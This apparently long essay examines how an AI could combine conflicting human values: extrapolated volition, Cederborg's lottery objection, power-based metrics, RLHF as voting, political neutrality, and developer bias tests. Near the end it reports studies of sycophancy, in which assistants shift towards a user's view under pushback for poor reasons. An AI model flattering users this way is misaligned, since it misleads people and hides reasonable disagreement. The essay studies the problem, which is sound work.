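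A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that equal weight for living people stands out from the alternatives. Others could propose equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, or for every human who has ever lived. A rich person could propose weights based on people's present influence, and a parent of many children could propose extra weight for future generations. The commenter adds that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, each person needs enough influence to have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of most of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. On the question of what a newly appointed dictator should do to avoid being a jerk, the commenter thinks people could justifiably object if he shared out all resources equally, and also if he did nothing.

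This seems right about conflict. If powerful people accept equal weights, it is probably because they think equal weights are fair, or because they expect a future so rich that a small share will be plenty. Such a future would satisfy people who just want comfortable lives, but as the commenter notes, many people also care about what happens beyond their own lives, and those wishes would still conflict.

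Starting from everyone equally satisfies anonymity, since it makes no difference who holds which view. The extrapolation is less neutral. Someone may believe that God speaks most clearly to the simple, and that people who knew more and thought faster would reason themselves out of their faith. Yudkowsky's answer to those who think a particular text is the source of all goodness is that better-informed people would discover this too. That is a fair answer to a believer who trusts reflection, but not to this one. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the extrapolation is fully neutral, and he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

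### Why it is only a first step

Yudkowsky writes that the procedure is meant "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The AI would ask what humanity wants to replace the procedure with, which might be a constitution, a different AI, a better way of extrapolating people's wishes, or nothing at all. He wanted this because he expected the programmers to make moral mistakes. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who give a superintelligence their own values and so commit the future to glorious deaths in battle. Modern programmers who wrote down their favourite principles might make a similar mistake without noticing.

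For the same reason, Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights itself.

Yudkowsky also refused to start by giving each person's volition control over that person's own life. People with separate control couldn't later rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. A collective procedure, however, could still decide to give everyone separate control. In his example, a six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult, and an AI that served the baby's individual volition might help it grow into a very intelligent baby. Perhaps a later civilisation would approve of this, but he didn't want to make that choice for it.

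Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of people are selfish even after extrapolation. Without a bill of rights, this majority might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also take away the votes of the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility but thinks that programmers who tried to rule it out would be taking over the world. He would still allow the programmers to refuse to switch the AI on, and to appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted result and says only yes or no.

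Arbital describes a more elaborate check:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and gives them a single vote for or against the first result.
3. If they vote against it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had the power to do so.
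4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital defends the check on the grounds that nobody has to let others turn his own power against him. This is a good reason to let people stop working on something they have come to regret. But the extrapolation is supposed to start from everyone equally, and the check gives a veto to engineers and donors but not to a farmer who has never heard of the project. The Greeks could also use this veto to block a future because it had too few glorious deaths.

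### A parliament with a dictator lottery

Arbital proposes using Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates bargain and vote, to combine conflicting volitions. The aim is to let minorities use their influence on whatever matters most to them. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a very rich future, so a small group who care strongly about animals should be able to secure protection for them by making concessions on other questions, without having to seize control of the AI.

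Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that Bostrom had proposed the parliament for a different purpose, to handle one person's moral uncertainty. Its delegates bargain expecting that a lottery will decide the outcome if they fail to agree. Among billions of people, that lottery gives each person a small chance of becoming dictator, and some people would do dreadful things as dictator.

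Suppose 99% of people agree about the best outcome, which is worth 1 to each of them, and an outcome in which they get nothing is worth 0. The other 1% are fanatics who would create a hell for everyone else, 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If bargaining fails, the majority can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing, so they would gain by conceding everything to the fanatics in return for an outcome worth 0.

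A smaller group needs a worse threat. If a fraction *p* of the population are fanatics and their hell is *h* times as bad as the best outcome is good, the lottery is worth less than nothing when *h* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That means *h* has to exceed 99 if the fanatics are 1% of the population, and 999,999 if they are one person in a million. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always invent something worse than whatever the fanatics ask for as a compromise. If 1% were fanatics and their hell were 10,000 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the lottery would be worth about −99, and the majority would accept a compromise almost as bad as the hell in the first example. In Cederborg's illustration, the compromise itself involves creating 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic to care about and tormenting them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

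The fanatics also need a reason to accept a compromise. If their scores were exactly the reverse of everyone else's, any deal better for the majority than the lottery would be worse for them, so they would refuse it. Cederborg assumes they would prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. They might also want something else, such as wealth.

The −0.01 is the least the majority would accept, and a good negotiator would get more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fanatics score the hell at 10, owning everything at 5 and the majority's ideal at 0, and that each side's score rises in proportion to its share of the world's resources. The lottery is then worth 0.1 to the fanatics. If the two groups bargained as single parties and used Nash's solution, the fanatics would get about 51.5% of the resources. If they had only wanted to own everything, with no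 wish to hurt anyone, the same method would have given them exactly 1%, so in the parliament their cruelty would gain them about half of the world's resources.

The threat works even though the AI never intends to hold the lottery, because the delegates bargain as if it were real. But without the lottery, as Cederborg notes, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and called it more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to implement the proposal, and that it was probably never a good idea for unenhanced humans to try.

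The delegates could start from a different disagreement point, such as the world as it is now. The fanatics would then have no threat to make, but a prisoner or a starving person would have much more to lose from a failed negotiation than a billionaire. The baseline matters for the same reason as at the river, but here the parties are dividing the whole future.

### Influence over preferences about oneself

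Cederborg traces the problem to a lack of control. When an AI combines the wishes of billions of people, some of those wishes are about Anna, and she has almost no influence over which of them it adopts. He thinks this is true of any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of Yudkowsky's proposal and an AI that follows majority votes. He proposes that the AI take a preference about Anna into account only if the preference expresses concern for her well-being, or if she would approve of the AI doing so. The same rule would protect everyone else.

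The rule removes the threat of hell. In the example above, the fanatics could still hope to own everything, but they would go back to getting 1%. The rule is also narrower than Dworkin's filter on external preferences, because Anna's wish for a wild river can count. Her wish is about a river, although Ben might say it is really about what he does with his land.

Many ordinary preferences concern two people. Anna wants Carla to stay out of her house, and Carla wants to go in. Anna's wish is about her own home, but it is also about Carla's movements, and Carla doesn't approve of it. If the AI ignores Anna's wish, the rule fails to protect her from a burglar. To count the wish, the AI needs to know that the house belongs to Anna, so it needs a theory of what people are entitled to, as the arbiter did.

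The rule also allows any preference that counts as concern for someone's well-being, whether or not that person approves. The inquisitor who loves the members of a sect and fears for their souls could ask the AI to change their beliefs painlessly while they sleep. To refuse him, the AI would have to hold that the change isn't good for them, which he disputes. Cederborg could drop this part of the rule and rely on approval alone, but then nobody could ask the AI to rescue a baby or an unconscious stranger unless the AI could determine what they would approve of.

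Cederborg's rule gives each person whose wishes the AI extrapolates some control over preferences about herself, but the new minds in his illustration don't exist yet and so aren't among these people. The rule as he states it might also fail to stop fanatics who wanted to create and torment such minds as an end in itself, and not to hurt anyone now alive.

Yudkowsky's argument against starting with individual control also applies to Cederborg's rule, which would settle part of the relation between the individual and the group before humanity had considered it. If the rule turned out to be a mistake, everyone it protected could resist changing it. But the argument is weaker against this rule than against complete individual control. A group that gains power over Anna can also do irreversible things to her, so the collective starting point isn't reliably reversible either.

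The parliament would create this incentive even if it did little harm, because the procedure would give extra influence to whichever people most wanted to hurt others. There are reasonable doubts about how much harm it would do, and so about whether the remedy is necessary. There may be hardly any true fanatics, and most of those might lose their fanaticism if they knew more. New kinds of minds might also be as capable of happiness as of suffering, which would weaken the threat of hell. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best is good, the lottery would be worth less than nothing only if fanatics made up more than half the population.

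### Other targets and what they assume

Several other targets need less information about people's wishes, or use it differently. Each depends on a judgement that some people reject.

| Target | What it assumes | Someone who would reject this |
|---|---|---|
| Principles from a fair process | People owe each other terms that all of them could accept | A theocrat who thinks God's law needs nobody's agreement |
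| Greater human power | It is good for people to be able to reach many different goals | A monk who took vows in order to have fewer options |
| A fixed floor of values, with pluralism above it | Someone can identify the values for the floor | Anyone whose way of life the floor forbids |
| A separate system for each person or group | People can mostly pursue their aims without getting in each other's way | Anna, if Ben's system gets him a dam |

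The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people could endorse despite different moral beliefs, and needn't identify the true morality first. In 2025, he and Geoff Keeling described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Like Larmore's position, this starts from what people owe one another, so it also leaves out any claim the river itself may have.

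In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want. The AI would form no beliefs about what people actually want, because preferences change and are hard to identify. In the model, a goal is a set of situations that a person might wish to bring about. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if she tried. It applies an exponent greater than 1, such as 2, to each probability and adds the results. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of this total.

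Someone who can choose either of two outcomes and be sure of getting it has *X* = 1² + 1² = 2, so her power is 1. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever she chooses has *X* = 4 × 0.5² = 1, so her power is 0. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

To combine different people's power, the AI can add up 1/*X* for everyone and try to keep the sum low. This gives priority to people with little power. If Anna has *X* = 8 and Ben has *X* = 2, their powers are 3 and 1, and the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. If both have *X* = 4, their powers are 2 and 2, and the sum is 0.5. Total power is 4 in both cases, but the AI prefers the equal distribution because its sum is lower. The AI maximises "softly", favouring better actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, to reduce the risks of over-optimisation.

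In a simplified version of the river example, the only possible goals are a wild river and a dam, and the AI treats each as equally likely for both people. If Ben controls the river, he can achieve either goal, so his *X* = 2. Anna succeeds only if Ben happens to want the same thing, so she has a 50% chance whichever goal she has, and her *X* = 0.5. The sum of 1/*X* is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If they share control and toss a coin when they disagree, each has a 75% chance of success and *X* = 1.125, so the sum is about 1.78. The AI would therefore prefer shared control, even though it doesn't know who wants the dam.

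This target has an advantage over the parliament. Since a probability can't exceed 1, nobody gains influence from an extremely intense preference, and a fanatic can't improve his position by imagining a worse hell. But the AI, like a coin toss, also takes no account of how much the river means to Anna.

The measure also requires someone to decide what counts as a separate goal. If the AI lists ten dam designs as ten goals, control of the river counts as more power for Ben than if it lists them as one. Heitzig and Potham advise against treating every final situation as a goal, partly because the measure would behave badly when the AI's model of the world became more detailed. The AI can take the goals from general knowledge about what people want, but then it has to judge which differences matter to them.

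A short list of fixed values, such as prohibitions on torture and slavery, would protect people from the worst results of any procedure. Within those limits, the system could serve each community by its own standards. Nearly everyone would accept some of these values. Yudkowsky's worry about getting three rights out of ten wrong suggests keeping the list short, but that leaves more for the rest of the procedure to decide. For example, the list wouldn't settle the choice between a wild river and a safe dam unless it already included wilderness or electricity.

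Giving people separate systems would postpone the question. Anna's system could help her campaign and Ben's could help him design turbines, and neither would have to be neutral. But the two systems would conflict over the river. Without a common rule, the stronger system would prevail, and whoever could pay for more computing power would have an advantage. Yudkowsky made much the same point about individual volitions, arguing that someone has to regulate how they interact. Separate systems are more attractive for diaries, prayers and dinner menus, where people's aims seldom conflict.

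### A single objective

Value pluralists can object to any target that has an AI maximize a single score. If the river and the dam are incomparable or on a par, any single score will misdescribe them, because it must rank one above the other or make them equal.

This doesn't prove that an AI with a single objective would act wrongly. If its score agrees with every comparison people can reasonably make, the highest-scoring option will never be worse than another on the list. Pluralists think either choice is permissible at the river, so they have little reason to object if the AI chooses the dam. Their objection is stronger when the AI decides a thousand such cases. A thousand human arbiters would probably protect some rivers and dam others. An AI that scored electricity slightly higher each time would dam them all, even though each decision would be permissible on its own.

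An AI that kept separate scores for separate values would avoid misdescribing them, but it would still have to act. If Anna and Ben were tied, it would need a coin flip or a bias to decide between them, as the arbiter did. Over many similar cases, it could also alternate between the sides and protect every second river. That would be fair to people who care how many rivers stay wild, but it wouldn't help someone who loves a river that the AI dams.

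### Who is on the list

The procedures for combining people's aims begin with a list of whose aims or power to consider. Heitzig and Potham's list contains the humans the AI interacts with. Arbital's proposal would extrapolate the aims of everyone alive, including young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people in cryonic storage if anyone can revive them. None of these three groups can support or oppose the project. The proposal includes them partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and partly because ignoring powerless people seems worse when they are alive than when they are dead.

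Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. If people would see on reflection that animals should have a say, their extrapolated volitions can give them one later. If the programmers include animals from the start, they may make a mistake permanent. Animals might also turn out to want strange things. Arbital imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world where they rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. Finally, people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

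The first reason rests on the assumption that what is right for humanity to do depends on what humans would want after reflection. Someone who thinks a pig's suffering matters whatever humans would want will see the same risk of permanent error in leaving pigs out. The last reason puts people who care about animals at a disadvantage. Anna would have to give up some of her influence over everything else to save the otters, while her neighbours could use all of theirs for their own benefit. Arbital accepts this and considers it fair between human beings. It adds that animals don't sponsor the project and can't get angry if it excludes them. But the same is true of babies, and the animals now alive will also be present when the AI starts work.

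One could protect animals without extrapolating their wishes. A rule against cruelty, for example, requires only some knowledge of what hurts them. The rule would have to be part of the floor, and whoever wrote it would have to decide whether it covers farming and fishing, and whether it protects wasps.

Arbital leaves out the dead because "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary, and because the living can decide to include the dead if they think that would be nice or fair. It adds that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, won't be able to complain. This practical argument would do little to persuade someone who believes that the living have a duty to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

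Future people raise a different difficulty, because the decision helps determine who they will be. If the arbiter approves the dam, many of the valley's residents in fifty years will have moved there for cheap electricity. If she protects the river, many will be people who like canoeing. Each plan would produce a future population that approves of it, so she can't choose between the plans by asking what future residents will want. She can still consider interests they will have in either case, such as safe drinking water.

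AI systems may have interests too, if some of them are conscious. In one of Arbital's examples, 90% of humanity would happily live in a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves. The artificial minds have no vote in that decision and depend on the conscience of the other 10%. Giving every artificial mind a vote would be risky, however, because people can copy software. There are about eight billion people, so a person who ran eight billion copies of one loyal system would control about half of the votes. Counting all the copies as one voter would prevent this, but would become harder to justify once the copies had lived different lives and begun to disagree.

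## How AI assistants handle contested values

People already ask chatbots whether abortion is wrong or whether a valley's residents should dam its river, though nobody has built an AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes. The chatbots' answers depend heavily on their training, which has usually relied in part on human ratings.

### Ratings as votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then adjust the chatbot so it produces high-scoring answers more often, while keeping its answers fairly close to those it gave before.

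The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an answer with score *a* beats an answer with score *b* with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, the reward model learns a gap of about 1.39 between the scores, since e to the power 1.39 is about 4, and 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. But it would learn the same gap if every rater picked the first answer four times out of five, so the scores don't show whether the raters were divided or each unsure.

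Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models trained on comparisons from raters who differ in ways the model has no information about, such as income. They proved that if the model can give any answer any score and learns from unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda counts. An answer's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. The mathematics was older, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace part of it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

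For example, suppose ten raters rank three answers to a question about the dam:

| Answer | Six raters | Four raters | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the dam | First | Third | 0.6 |
| Balanced | Second | First | 0.7 |
| For the wild river | Third | Second | 0.2 |

Four of the ten raters prefer the balanced answer to the answer for the dam, and all ten prefer it to the answer for the river, so its average is 0.7. The reward model gives it the highest score, although six raters prefer the answer for the dam. That may be a good result. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours answers most people can accept over answers that divide them, though critics complain that it favours bland ones.

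Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the raters can also manipulate it. If the six who favour the dam pretend to like the balanced answer least, its Borda count drops to 0.4 and their favourite wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the chatbot learns to do that. No method can reliably recover the average gain from such comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous, as it was with Hare's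 fanatic.

The researchers also tested reward models on a real dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, the reward models scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time after training on the helpfulness ratings, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% after training on both. The researchers then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would indicate a conflict. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13.4%, with only a slight loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

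### What later work has added

Halpern and colleagues survey several further problems, including one that arises when developers clean their data. Many developers record only which answer the majority preferred in each comparison. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win. In the example above, the answer for the dam wins both of its contests and gets the highest score, so this seemingly harmless cleaning changes the winner.

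Near-duplicates can also change which answer wins. Suppose the chatbot generates four slightly different balanced answers, and raters split evenly between them. Each now has a Borda count of (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.58, so the answer for the dam wins with 0.6. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the sample, but someone has to decide how to measure resemblance.

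Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that some such models can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have found a way to prevent this by reweighting the comparisons.

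*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on how far the Borda winner's average benefit can fall below the best answer's. Suppose each rater's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably raters pick the answer that benefits them more. The best answer's average benefit is then at most (β/2 × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ))² times the Borda winner's. This factor is about 1.17 if β is 1 and about 6.4 if β is 5, so the guarantee gets weaker as raters get more reliable. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better answer, however small the difference, so her choices don't show how much more it benefits her.

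Some researchers would replace the single score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) is named after a rule that picks a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In Anna, Ben and Carla's voting cycle, the rule would give the river, the dam and the quarry a one-third chance each. But an answer that beats every other gets all the probability, so the ten raters' chatbot would always argue for the dam and never for what the other 40% prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes alignment in proportion to the population, under which the chatbot would presumably argue for the dam only some of the time.

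Developers could also ask each rater to compare more than one pair. If each rater compares only one pair, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposite views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these populations apart under fairly mild conditions.

Many assistants now learn partly from written principles. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody still has to choose the principles and resolve conflicts between them. A common choice, at least for politics, is neutrality.

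### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be completely neutral politically. They repeat two familiar objections, that neutrality relies on values of its own and that inaction helps the stronger side. They also argue that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position, and that nobody could confirm an assistant's neutrality because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hard to know. Bias also gets in through training data and raters, and because a model's answers are partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

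Most of these reasons count against neutrality of effect, or against a neutrality that relies on no values. They count much less against neutrality of justification, which Fisher and colleagues concede may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. The title therefore claims more than the argument shows, though the paper's practical conclusion is more modest. Drawing on Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees, they suggest eight ways to approximate it, for a single output, a whole system or all the systems in use.

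| Technique | What happens | Sense of neutrality | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (output) | The assistant declines to answer | Treatment: no side gets help | Usefulness, users' control |
| Avoidance (output) | It gives related facts but no answer | Treatment: every side gets the same facts | Clarity, users' control |
| Reasonable pluralism (output) | It presents all reasonable views | Treatment: every reasonable side gets a hearing | Safety, clarity |
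| Output transparency (output) | It labels a biased answer as biased | None, only disclosure | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality (system) | It answers similar questions alike, whoever asks | Dispositional | Users' control |
| Reflective neutrality (system) | It mirrors each user's own bias | Treatment: each user gets help with her own view | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency (system) | The developer publishes the system's biases | None, only disclosure | Safety, fairness |
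| Neutrality through diversity (all systems) | Systems with different biases compete | Closest to effect, across all systems | Safety, clarity |

Fisher and colleagues don't sort the techniques by sense of neutrality, and some would fit under more than one. None directly addresses neutrality of justification, which concerns the developer's reasons rather than the assistant's behaviour.

Two of the techniques, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, conflict. If Anna and Ben both ask whether dams do more harm than good, an assistant following uniform neutrality must give them the same answer, while one following reflective neutrality can tell each of them what they already believe. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* takes a position between the two, letting users adjust the tone and set instructions while the facts stay the same.

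The output techniques also depend on baselines. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant avoids the question by replying that schools now get 30%, the user may take this fact as an endorsement of the status quo. Pluralism requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and giving a poorly supported view equal space can mislead people about its merits. An assistant that refuses to discuss a minority's legal rights may hurt the people who most need to know them.

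An assistant has one advantage over the arbiter because it can write Anna a good speech against the dam and Ben a good speech for it, whereas the arbiter has only one permit to give. But the assistant faces the same difficulty as the arbiter when someone asks it whether Anna or Ben is right, or when the valley's council lets it decide.

Fisher and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while Llama took a side in 8.1% of its answers and R1 in about 21%. For questions about universal rights, which were based on the UN's declaration, the researchers had decided that an assistant should answer directly. Claude instead presented several views 68.8% of the time, which was too balanced by their standard. Someone who thinks human rights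 are a contested Western doctrine would have marked the same answers as correct.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

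On OpenAI's test of political bias in ChatGPT, the older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. OpenAI guided the grading with reference answers that followed its own published standards, and even these didn't score zero. The test therefore measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) thought that OpenAI's paper, read closely, revealed something different from what the company's talk of objectivity suggested.

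OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If only one answer in a thousand were about politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers with each other instead of with an ideal answer. The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from each side, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

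Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses for even-handedness, and GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. Claude failed some pairs of responses that GPT-5 passed, in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The graders were partly disagreeing about whether an assistant can be even-handed without being equally helpful to both sides. Even when graders agree, they may be wrong, since models trained on similar material may share a bias.

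The comparison may have favoured Claude slightly, though Gemini still came first. Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

A more basic limitation is that symmrical requests don't always deserve symmetrical answers. If the evidence is much better on one side, an honest assistant will write a stronger case for that side, and the test may mark the assistant down for this. A model could also argue both sides equally well on request and still lean one way when it has to choose. OpenAI's method can handle unequal evidence, because whoever writes the reference answer can account for it, but that person's judgement then becomes the baseline.

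In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, which leaves little room for improvement on this measure. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported results on bias and integrity comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in April that it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

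Outsiders have tested models against other baselines. Fisher and colleagues compared models' responses with the kind of response the researchers thought each question deserved. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors asked users what they perceived. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left when discussing contentious topics, and that many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Because members of both parties saw the same slant, the result is hard to dismiss as conservative grievance. But perceptions depend on where users think the middle is. If public opinion moved to the right, the same answer would seem further to the left.

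These results are consistent with the developers' scores, because a model can give both sides equal help on request and still describe immigration, unprompted, in words that most users associate with one party.

### Showing disagreement

Anthropic's test covers one answer to one short request. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the worst failures occur later in a conversation, when the user pushes back. Raters tend to reward agreement, so assistants learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. An assistant might tell Anna that wild rivers are priceless and tell Ben that cheap power matters more. This would be reflective neutrality, although nobody had chosen it. The assistant's answers to the whole valley would include a healthy range of views, but neither Anna nor Ben would have met a view they didn't already hold.

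Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to show disagreement instead of smoothing it over, and they describe three habits that would help. In "scoping", the assistant states the limits of any view it expresses. In "signalling", it points out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones. In "repair", it changes its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or an overlooked value, and not because the user is annoyed. They illustrate the problem with a small test of 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models often shifted towards the user's view on contested questions, and their reasons were poor.

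The proposal conflicts with some developers' idea of neutrality. One character trait that Anthropic has used in training is that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. If Anna asks for help with a speech, she may reasonably resent a paragraph on the benefits of electricity. Signalling seems more appropriate when she asks what to think than when she asks for help expressing her view. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but did so in only 46% of its responses, though many of the requests were for persuasive writing.

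Repair is easier to defend, since few people would openly ask for an adviser who gives in to whoever complains most. But someone still has to decide which reasons for changing a position are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that people contest this too. An assistant that revised its view of a dam after reading an engineer's report would probably pass, but if it did so after reading scripture, the result might depend on the grader's own convictions.

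### What governments have asked for

When Anthropic published its test, Fortune (2025) connected it with the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order defines a neutral model as one that does not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on putting these requirements into contracts.

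The obvious objection is that this definition takes sides. Americans disagree about whether DEI is a dogma or a demand of justice, and the order's definition of neutrality treats it as a dogma. One can test this by swapping the options, as voting theorists do. Supporters of this order would hardly call it neutral if another president banned "dogmas such as the traditional family" from federal software.

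A defender can reply that the order's example doesn't define its general rule, which covers partisan judgements of every kind. The order cites actual incidents, including an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, so it could be compared to a referee who penalises one team and is still neutral. The government is also acting as a customer, and the order leaves private buyers free to choose any model. The order also lets developers build in judgements that users can easily discover, which leaves room for something like Fisher and colleagues' system transparency.

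This defence depends on how agencies enforce the rule. They would satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's dispositional neutrality if they rejected a model slanted towards a conservative doctrine as readily as one slanted towards DEI. But because a company that wants to keep its contract has only one example of a forbidden dogma, it may decide it is safer to slant its model the other way.
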